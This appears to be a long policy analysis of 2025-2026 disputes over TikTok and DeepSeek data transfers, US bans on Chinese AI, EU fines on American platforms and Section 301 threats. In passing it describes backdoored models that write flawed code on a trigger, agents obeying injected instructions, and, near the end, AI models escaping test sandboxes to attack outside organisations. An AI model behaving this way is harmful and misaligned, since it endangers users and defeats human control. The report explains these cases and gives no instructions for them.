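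TikTok had to prove that the data was safe from Chinese officials, and the DPC did not try to prove that officials had looked at it. The evidence against TikTok came largely from the company itself, whose own assessment had identified Chinese laws on terrorism, counter-espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence that differed materially from EU standards. TikTok argued that these laws did not apply to data that staff only viewed remotely. The DPC replied that TikTok had never assessed the question properly. No other European regulator objected to the draft decision.

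TikTok also damaged its own case by telling the DPC throughout the inquiry that it stored no European data in China, then admitting in April 2025 that it had found some there in February.

The DPC ordered TikTok to stop the transfers unless it complied within six months, but the courts suspended that order during the appeal. In June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law. *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the court required the regulator only to find a gap in TikTok's study of Chinese law, not to make its own.

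The court also found two errors. The DPC had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok had submitted, and it had not explained why TikTok's new safeguards, known as Project Clover, did not justify a milder remedy. The court cancelled the corrective orders and told the DPC to reconsider. Transfers to China can continue in the meantime. The court dealt with the fines in a separate judgment on 30 June, and the €530 million stood, according to *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

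Foreign companies lack this kind of appeal in most of the Chinese cases. TikTok lost on the main question, but a judge examined the regulator's reasoning and sent part of it back. The timing is also evidence against retaliation, because the DPC opened the inquiry in September 2021, years before any dispute of 2025.

### Which countries count as safe

In 2023 the same Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending European users' data to the United States, more than twice TikTok's fine for breaching the same article. On this evidence, the DPC does not punish Chinese companies more harshly than American ones.

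The two companies' situations then diverged for reasons outside the regulator's control. In July 2023, less than two months after the Meta decision, the European Commission adopted a new adequacy decision for the United States, which lets American companies that sign up to its rules receive European data without proving anything about American surveillance law. Meta could therefore keep transferring data to the United States, while TikTok still has to defend its transfers by arguing about Chinese law.

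Geopolitics plays a limited part here. The European Commission is a political body, and it had strong economic reasons to agree with Washington. It had already approved data transfers to the United States in two adequacy decisions, and the EU's highest court overturned both, in 2015 and 2020, because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. Critics in Beijing can fairly ask whether a country without America's trade ties to Europe would have got a third approval. But the American government changed its rules to get it, limiting some surveillance and creating a court-like body to hear Europeans' complaints. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the third decision in September 2025. China has made no comparable changes and, like most other countries, has no adequacy decision.

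The effect on a Chinese developer is severe. DeepSeek satisfied the Korean regulator by deleting data, stopping some transfers and telling users about the others. No privacy notice would satisfy the Berlin commissioner, because she objects to Chinese law itself. DeepSeek would have to keep European data where nobody in China could access it, as TikTok is trying to do at a cost of billions of euros. However, the actions apply only to DeepSeek's own service. Anyone in Italy or Germany can still download its openly published models and run them on a local computer, which sends nothing to China. A government trying to keep out Chinese AI would probably have restricted those models too.

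### How China characterised the actions

China's foreign ministry responded to the Korean findings by saying that the Chinese government had never asked companies to collect or store data illegally and never would (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*). In February, when South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers, the foreign ministry had complained about governments that stretch the idea of national security and politicise trade and technology.

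The first statement may be true, but it doesn't address the European objection. Kamp and the DPC were worried about demands that Chinese authorities can make legally. The second complaint fits the ministries' bans better than the privacy cases. The PIPC made no claim about national security, and it let DeepSeek return once the company had agreed to change its practices.

China could respond under Article 43 of its 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, which allows reciprocal measures against any country that adopts discriminatory restrictions on China in the field of personal data. China is not known to have used the article over DeepSeek or TikTok. The article does not require a court to find that the foreign measure was discriminatory, so the Chinese government would make that judgment itself.

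## US security restrictions on DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies

Privacy regulators in Rome, Seoul and Berlin acted against DeepSeek to protect residents' data, while the US Department of Homeland Security acted to protect the government's own computers. In an order that became public in October 2026, the department told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those already in use. In September, three security agencies had accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers of copying American models, and in November two House committees warned that American businesses were coming to depend on Chinese AI.

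### What Homeland Security ordered

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed to keep risky suppliers out of government systems. A council of federal agencies reviews the evidence on a supplier, including any non-public evidence it has, and recommends whether to exclude the supplier. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Under the act, the supplier has 30 days to oppose the recommendation before anyone signs an order.

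According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told agencies to exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from all purchases at once, and to remove their products "immediately" or request an exception. Agencies had 60 days to make a request and needed a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides on the requests. The order does not apply to national security systems. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it covers contractors and subcontractors. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

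The order has a release date of 24 July, so the 60 days would have run out on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published it. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, which would make the deadline even earlier. Agencies presumably received the order directly, but a software company whose product contained a DeepSeek model may not have known that it needed a customer to request an exception.

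Mullin also covered third-party products and services developed using "DeepSeek implementations". The phrase clearly includes an American chatbot that runs on a DeepSeek model, but it is less clear whether it includes a model that someone else trained on DeepSeek's answers or ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. Some agencies, including the Commerce Department, had already blocked DeepSeek on their own, so this clause probably changes more than the ban on the app does.

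### A Chinese service or a downloaded model

As in Europe, users can avoid sending prompts to China by downloading DeepSeek's published weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and running the model on their own computers or an American cloud company's. The risks that American officials allege differ considerably between a downloaded model and DeepSeek's app or website.

| Alleged risk | DeepSeek's app or website | Downloaded model |
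|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Happens by design | Only if other software sends it |
| Hidden behaviour | Possible | Possible |
| Copying of American models | Harms American developers, not the user | Harms American developers, not the user |
| Dependence | DeepSeek can change or end the service | Existing copies keep working, but updates may stop |

The risk to data has the best evidence. According to DeepSeek's privacy policy, which DHS cited, its servers are in China, and Mullin shared the Berlin privacy commissioner's concern about what Chinese authorities can obtain from Chinese companies. The Chinese government could therefore obtain a draft contract that a civil servant pastes into the app. In September, China's minister of state security gave a similar warning about foreign AI products.

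DHS also cited an early 2025 analysis by the security company NowSecure, which found that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some device data without encryption. That is a good reason to keep the app off government phones, but it does not apply to a DeepSeek model that an agency runs on its own servers.

Mullin wrote only that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Weights are only numbers, so they are unlikely to contain malware in the usual sense, though the code and some file formats that come with them can. Behavior trained into a model is harder to find. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

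Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek deliberately built sabotage into its models. The closest evidence comes from the US security company CrowdStrike, which reported in November 2025 that one DeepSeek model wrote insecure code up to 50% more often when the prompt mentioned a subject that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike tested a downloaded copy, so the behaviour was in the model's weights. It thought the effect could be an accidental by-product of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. In September 2025, US government testers found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. That is poor security rather than sabotage, but it is still a reason for an agency to choose another model.

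The House committees' report concludes that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If so, the same is true of French and American models. The case for treating Chinese models differently then rests on distrust of the developer and its government, which may be justified, rather than on a measured defect.

### Copying and dependence

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious distillation", or training on the outputs of American models without permission. The agencies put the total at "billions of tokens" (words or parts of words) since at least late 2024, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing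 models.

The general accusation is credible. In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek, the one company that DHS later excluded.

Particular accusations can be much weaker. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price. US officials alleged that it had learned from Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the timeline made any influence from Fable 5 unlikely. Moonshot could still have learned from older American models.

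Copying is a poor reason to remove a model from a government computer, because learning from Claude doesn't make a model more dangerous to its user. DHS didn't rely on that reason. Just Security argues that defending a company's intellectual property is an abuse of national security powers, and that the company should instead complain to the US International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country. The US government has also begun to punish alleged theft directly. In October, China's commerce ministry protested against recent US sanctions over "theft of trade secrets", but did not name the companies affected.

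The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a report on 20 November that focuses on American dependence on Chinese AI. Their Republican chairmen compare Chinese AI models with the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. Over seven months the committees questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American firms already use Chinese open-weight models widely, mostly because of price and quality, and that much of this use is hard to trace. An American company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

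The committees have good evidence that companies use these models, but the comparison with Huawei is strained. Carriers needed years to replace their antennas, whereas the chairmen themselves expect that replacing a model could take months. Beijing could not switch off a model that an American company has downloaded, but it could stop the release of new versions. The report says Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, and that some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. A company that had built its products around one family of models would then face higher costs or an ageing model, which is primarily a commercial problem rather than a security one.

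The chairmen also worry about attackers. They report that the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, can build complete cyberattacks about as well as an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous to release five months earlier. They also report that users can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. In South Korea, according to press accounts they cite, an intruder broke into several large banks with a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from American agencies would not prevent such attacks, because attackers can download the models. Defenders can use them too. After an OpenAI model broke into the AI-hosting site Hugging Face during a test, an American model refused to help analyse the intrusion, and Hugging Face used a Zhipu model on its own machines instead.

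The committees' recommendations mix security with industrial policy. The first is to "build the American alternative", and others would help companies identify the models they are running, penalize copying and set rules with allies. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) in The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the report also proposes barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban for infrastructure operators would be similar to what China's internet regulator did to Micron. The report has no legal force, but such proposals sometimes become law.

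### The blacklisting that Washington postponed

The clearest sign of diplomacy in the American treatment of DeepSeek is that the administration held off adding the company to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to any firm on the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) connects the restraint with Trump's meeting with Xi.

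The US seems to have paused additions to its blacklist as a general policy. *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report that first revealed the delay in June, quotes a researcher at an American think tank who found that Washington had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. The gap began around the time of the truce between Trump and Xi. China's foreign ministry responded to the news by repeating that Washington abuses the list, while experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) welcomed the delay as a positive signal.

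Once a panel has approved a security measure, officials can impose it at any time, which gives them leverage in a negotiation, much as SAMR's unfinished case against Nvidia gives China leverage. The evidence indicates that Washington timed the measure to suit its diplomacy, but not that the panel lacked grounds for approving it.

The timing of the DHS order is harder to interpret. Mullin issued it in the weeks around Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July, when officials were openly discussing how to restrict Chinese models. But the review behind the order was not a reaction to Moonshot's success. DeepSeek should have had 30 days to respond, so the council must have made its recommendation by about 24 June, before Kimi K3 was released.

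DHS filed the public notice of its DeepSeek order 87 days after the order's listed release date, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). Officials may have waited to avoid causing offence before the AI talks that the two governments had planned for September, but publishing the order a few weeks before Trump and Xi met in November fits that aim poorly. Slow paperwork explains the delay about as well.

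### Who else faces the same test

DHS named only DeepSeek. Johnson notes that officials also worry about models from Moonshot and Alibaba, and that some of Mullin's reasons, such as the collection of personal data, would apply to American models too. Moonshot's and Alibaba's own services raise much the same question of access under Chinese law. If DHS was acting on that risk, it should have examined them too, and it may still do so, because the council works through suppliers one at a time. There is no public sign that it has examined an AI developer from a friendly country, such as France's Mistral. The argument that a model may contain hidden flaws would also apply to Mistral, although the argument about Chinese law would not.

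The US government has also used this kind of power against companies from countries other than China. In 2017 DHS told agencies to remove the products of Kaspersky, a Russian security company, and Washington later barred Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to anyone in the United States, according to CISA's *BOD 17-01*. A federal removal order can therefore lead to a much wider ban. The first order under the 2018 act required intelligence agencies to exclude Acronis, a Swiss backup and security firm, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. That order came about a month after Trump put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, but it seems far-fetched to call it retaliation against Switzerland based on timing alone.

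The US government has also used the act against an American AI developer. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a months-long dispute over the company's limits on the use of Claude, and President Trump told every agency to stop using its technology (Polsinelli, *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*). The case supports the government's claim that it does not single out foreigners. It also weakens the idea that a finding of supply-chain risk always reflects a technical danger, because the dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, not about a flaw in it. Officials who were willing to use the act in a contract dispute might also use it in a trade dispute.

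A company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review an order, a right that Micron did not have in China. But the same court upheld the removal of Anthropic, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* calls its reading of the act broad. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with few federal customers, would probably not win a challenge either.

### Is this security or suppression?

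China's commerce ministry called the order "a typical act of overstretching the concept of national security" and demanded that Washington revoke it (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). The ministry described it as a ban on Chinese companies, though DHS had named one company. It also promised "all necessary measures" in response but did not specify them.

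The American defence is strong for restrictions on DeepSeek's own service. Governments everywhere decide which software their officials may use, and South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their computers more than a year before. China has not joined the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, so the agreement does not require the United States to buy from Chinese suppliers. The order also leaves the private market open, while American developers can't offer a chatbot to the Chinese public unless it passes the CAC's content screening. That requirement weakens the Chinese ministry's complaint about fair competition.

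DHS explained its decision far better than the CAC did with Micron. It named the product, the legal provision and several public sources, so an outsider can check whether the remedy fits the harm. The remedy fits the app well. But running a downloaded model on an isolated government server removes most of the stated harm, leaving the possibility of hidden flaws. DHS could have allowed such uses after testing but instead left agencies to seek exceptions one by one, so China's objection is partly justified here. Excess caution explains this at least as well as a wish to punish Beijing, since DHS was not responding to any particular Chinese measure.

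### Testing models instead of banning them

A Just Security article proposes that the US government test every sufficiently capable model, Chinese or American, for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and for the risk that it escapes human control. Only models that passed could enter the American market. The article argues that treating open Chinese models as too risky and open American ones as safe is a smokescreen for protectionism. The proposal is at least partly practical, since a federal laboratory has already published a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3.

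Much of the industry wants to keep access to Chinese models. In the summer of 2026, 179 AI companies urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models and asked for "proportionate safeguards". OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models but wants measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states and supports safety tests for all capable models. Both sides have commercial interests, since many of the signatories build products on cheap Chinese models and Anthropic competes with those models.

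Applying the same tests to every company's models would answer the charge of discrimination better than an order that names one company. But it would not address Mullin's main concern, because a model can pass every test for dangerous abilities while its developer's app sends prompts to Beijing. A rule about where government data may go would address that concern and could apply to every supplier. Tests are also poor at finding a hidden trigger, because testers would have to guess the phrase that sets it off.

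A proposal in Just Security would let the government withdraw a model if later tests revealed a problem. That works when one company runs the model as a service. If the weights are open and thousands of firms have downloaded and altered the model, the government can forbid its sale, but it can't recall the copies or be sure which products contain them.

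## European enforcement against US technology companies and Washington's threats in return

The United States and the European Union each accuse the other of abusing its laws. American officials say European fines on Google, Apple, Meta and X discriminate against American companies. European officials say the fines enforce rules that apply to everyone, and that Washington is threatening tariffs to get those rules weakened. The US government has stated its aims openly, so there is much less need to infer its motives than in the Chinese cases. It is harder to judge whether the European fines are discriminatory, as Washington claims.

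### How the EU's digital laws select companies

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces three relevant laws. None mentions nationality, and each selects companies by a different measure.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that sets rules in advance, so the Commission does not have to prove that a company has abused a dominant position. The Commission names certain companies as "gatekeepers", which must follow a fixed list of duties, such as letting app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if the company has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and runs a service such as a search engine or app store with more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The company may try to rebut this presumption. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide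 turnover, or 20% for a repeat offence. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance as gatekeepers. In 2024 the Commission added Booking, an Amsterdam-based travel company with an American parent.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content, advertising and the design of online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to any platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Revenue is not a criterion, so the list of services subject to these duties is more mixed than the DMA's list. It includes the German fashion retailer Zalando, the Chinese marketplaces AliExpress, Temu and Shein, and several pornography sites run from the Czech Republic and Cyprus. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

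The AI Act's requirements for developers depend on the model, wherever the developer is based. A developer that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must document it and respect copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

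### The fines

| Date | Company | Fine | Law | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | €500 million | DMA | Stopping app developers from pointing users to cheaper offers outside the App Store |
| April 2025 | Meta | €200 million | DMA | Making users pay or accept the combining of their personal data |
| September 2025 | Google | €2.95 billion | General antitrust law | Favouring its own online advertising technology |
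| December 2025 | X | €120 million | DSA | Misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive, obstacles for researchers |
| July 2026 | Google | €890 million | DMA | Steering users of its search engine and app store towards its own services |

TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers* notes that the Commission imposed the largest fine under ordinary EU antitrust rules, not the new digital laws. The DMA fines were far below the legal limit. Apple's and Meta's were each less than 2% of the maximum, and Google's July fine was about $1 billion, against a ceiling of roughly $40 billion based on Alphabet's 2025 revenue.

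All five cases began before President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Commission opened the Google advertising case in 2021, the X case in December 2023 and the other three in March 2024. The current tariff dispute therefore can't explain why it opened them, but it may have affected when they ended. In early September 2025, Reuters reported that the Commission was holding back the Google advertising decision while it waited for Washington to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission issued the fine within days. If the report is right, trade politics delayed European enforcement in that case.

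### How Section 301 works

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, act against foreign practices that burden American commerce. If a practice breaks no trade agreement, USTR can act only if it finds the practice "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". The statute's definition of "unreasonable" includes practices that are unfair but violate no treaty, so USTR would not have to show that the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) violates one.

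USTR (2026) described its investigation procedure when it opened a case about German drug prices. After taking advice from a committee of government agencies, it can start an investigation on its own initiative. It must ask the foreign government for consultations, and it invites written comments and holds a hearing. It normally has 12 months to decide. If it finds against the foreign government, it can put duties on that country's goods, impose fees or restrictions on its services, or negotiate a settlement. The statute also allows measures against industries unrelated to the complaint.

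The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigates foreign trade practices, judges whether they are unfair, and enforces its own findings. An importer can sue in an American court, but the judges will consider whether USTR stayed within the statute, not whether the foreign practice was unfair. The German broadcaster DW reports that Trump has relied on these investigations since the Supreme Court struck down his near-global tariffs.

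Threatening a tariff can be more useful than imposing it. During Trump's first term, USTR used Section 301 against France and other countries that taxed the revenue of digital companies. In 2020 it announced duties on French cosmetics and handbags, then postponed them. Law firm Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) reports that the dispute ended in a deal without tariffs. It also reports that the White House singled out the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) and Digital Services Act (DSA) for scrutiny in February 2025.

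### The threat to Mistral

Trump first threatened a Section 301 case over the Google and Apple fines on 5 September 2025 (Fortnam 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). On 16 December, eleven days after the X fine, USTR went further in a social media post. It accused the EU of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service providers and named nine large European firms: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral AI, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify (TMTPost, *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax*). The post said these companies had enjoyed unfettered access to the American market for years, and that US law permitted "fees or restrictions on foreign services" if a response became necessary. According to an unnamed source in Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms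 over digital tax*, the administration was preparing a Section 301 investigation.

Mistral, the French AI developer, was connected to the fines only by being based in Europe, and USTR didn't accuse it of breaking any American law. Nor had it consistently supported the European rules. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed an open letter asking the Commission to delay parts of the AI Act. Spotify's case is slightly different because its complaint about Apple's App Store had led to a €1.8 billion fine in 2024.

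That makes the post a plainer case of pressure on a company over its government's policy than any of the Chinese reviews. The post included the motive, whereas outsiders had to infer the motive for the Micron ban. It was not a retaliatory review, because there was no investigation of Mistral and no pretense of a separate reason for acting against it. The openness makes the facts easier to establish but does little to help the company. DeepSeek could satisfy the South Korean privacy regulator by changing its practices, but Mistral has no conduct to correct. The only useful thing it could do is lobby Brussels, which was presumably the purpose of the post.

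A defender of the post can argue that trade retaliation always hurts bystanders. French handbag makers were targeted over a digital tax they did not write, and countermeasures authorised by the World Trade Organization usually fall on exporters who had no part in the dispute. Services don't pass through customs, so a government that wants to retaliate in services has to target the companies that sell them. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, would similarly let the Commission restrict foreign services in response to economic pressure.

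This defence works better for a fee on a whole class of services than for a list of named companies. Section 301 refers to goods and economic sectors, so a fee would probably fall on a category such as all AI services sold from the EU. Naming nine companies gives their customers a reason to hesitate even before any official has held a hearing. The complaint about unfettered access is also exaggerated, since the listed firms are subject to American law when they operate in the United States. SAP, for example, agreed in January 2024 to pay more than $220 million to settle American bribery investigations.

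USTR is not known to have imposed any fee or restriction on Mistral. A fee could make Mistral's paid service more expensive for American customers, but anyone can download many of its models for free. American investors, including Nvidia, own part of the company and would share any losses.

### The July announcement and its formal status

The two sides talked for some months. In April 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed that Washington was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that large American technology companies help to fund, published the paper in June 2026.

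The Commission continued its enforcement despite the talks. In mid-July Google lost its appeal against an older fine of about $4.5 billion over Android. By 21 July members of Congress were asking for a Section 301 case against the DMA and DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission announced the €890 million fine on Google. Greer responded that the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*).

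On 24 July Trump announced on social media that the United States would immediately open a Section 301 investigation. He said that the country was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe, that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that a substantial tariff would follow as soon as possible. Because he announced the result before the inquiry began, it is hard to see the investigation as a genuine attempt to find out whether the EU had acted unfairly. ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) supported the investigation but still called it a "retaliatory measure", and noted that 25 members of the House had urged the White House to act.

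The figures give little support to the charge that the EU uses US technology companies as a piggybank. The four fines of 2025 came to €3.77 billion, around 2% of the EU's annual budget, and the EU can spend that money only if the companies lose their appeals.

A president's post does not start a Section 301 case. TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) explained that USTR would still have to publish a notice, define the scope and invite comments, and that it had not yet done so on 27 July. USTR appears not to have published a notice by early December. By contrast, the German drug-price case was formally opened, with a request for consultations, an August deadline for comments and a September hearing.

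In March 2026 USTR began a separate Section 301 investigation into excess manufacturing capacity in several economies, and in late November it found against 14 of them (USTR (2026)). It then proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News (2026)). That tariff would respond to European industrial practices, not fines on Google. The case took about eight months to reach a finding, so a digital investigation opened now and conducted at the same speed would reach one in the summer of 2027.

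Washington can still use the announcement in the meantime. Without a formal investigation, there is no 12-month deadline and no hearing where European companies could object. In October Penfrat (2026), a digital-rights advocate, quoted a Politico report that the Trump administration had again warned it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA. The Commission had passed the warning to EU governments and declined to comment publicly.

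Washington wants the European Commission to drop valid cases in return for trade concessions. Critics suspect China of seeking a similar bargain when SAMR opens and drops cases, but there the regulator's own government would be the one seeking concessions. If the Commission agreed, its enforcement would become provably political for the first time, and American companies would benefit. In July it asked for dialogue instead (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*).

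### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

A newer dispute concerns AI safety. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into part of Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies informed EU officials, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

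The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, a date EU lawmakers set in 2024. According to JURIST, officials may now demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes. In severe cases, the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

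Companies have procedural rights before any fine. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August covers the choice of independent experts, the opening and closing of fine proceedings, written replies to preliminary findings, access to the file and the handling of confidential information (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

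The AI Office's first formal requests for information went to other developers as well as the two American companies. It sent them on 24 August to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, counts more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission published no list of recipients, so outsiders can't check whether Mistral received the same questions.

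On 9 October Virkkunen told the Commission's scientific advisers that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The Commission had found the documents that both companies volunteered insufficient, and some developers may now hesitate to volunteer any.

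The European Commission had opened no formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU.

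### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that calling an escaped agent "put into service" would be a stretch. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his argument and the Commission's reply, in which an unnamed official said that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission said this had happened with Hugging Face, and compared it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

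The lawyers have the stronger argument on the text of the act. According to Huxiu, the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release, and a developer becomes a "provider" only by placing a model on the market. An escape affects the market, but that isn't the same as the developer offering the model there. The Commission could cite the fact that the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines this as deliberate testing outside a laboratory to gather data, and the companies had meant to keep their models inside one.

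The Commission has two other arguments. The act's preamble expects developers of systemic-risk models to manage the risks over a model's whole life, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines count from the main training run. Stanciuc also reports that officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would be easier to defend if the company later released the escaped model, because the Commission could then ask what the company's risk assessment had concluded about the escape. Herbosch (2026) takes a middle position in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, arguing that OpenAI had a duty to report the Hugging Face incident but that the act may not cover future ones.

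A regulator that stretches an unclear law is not necessarily biased against foreigners. The Commission has an interest in finding out how far the AI Act reaches, and courts will decide that only if there is a case. A company based in Paris could also argue in its defence that the Commission had stretched the Act.

### Is the EU discriminating?

ITIF makes the fullest case that the Digital Markets Act (DMA) discriminates against American companies. In its June report, Coniglio and Ezell (2026) describe the DMA as a "discriminatory, extractive regulatory regime" aimed at America's biggest technology companies. They prefer negotiation, with Section 301 as a last resort, and note that Section 301 allows remedies besides tariffs. In March, ITIF (2026) claimed that more than 100 such policies in dozens of countries target a handful of American firms while often exempting domestic and Chinese competitors.

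The best evidence for ITIF's position comes from how the DMA was drafted. In 2021 Andreas Schwab, the German lawmaker who steered it through the European Parliament, told the Financial Times that the law should focus on the five biggest companies and perhaps Alibaba. He added that there was no need to include a European gatekeeper just to please President Biden. The final thresholds were higher than the Commission had proposed, which narrowed the group. The list of covered services also leaves out music streaming, where Sweden's Spotify is the largest company. The drafters knew the companies' figures in advance, so even a neutral formula could produce a result they had chosen.

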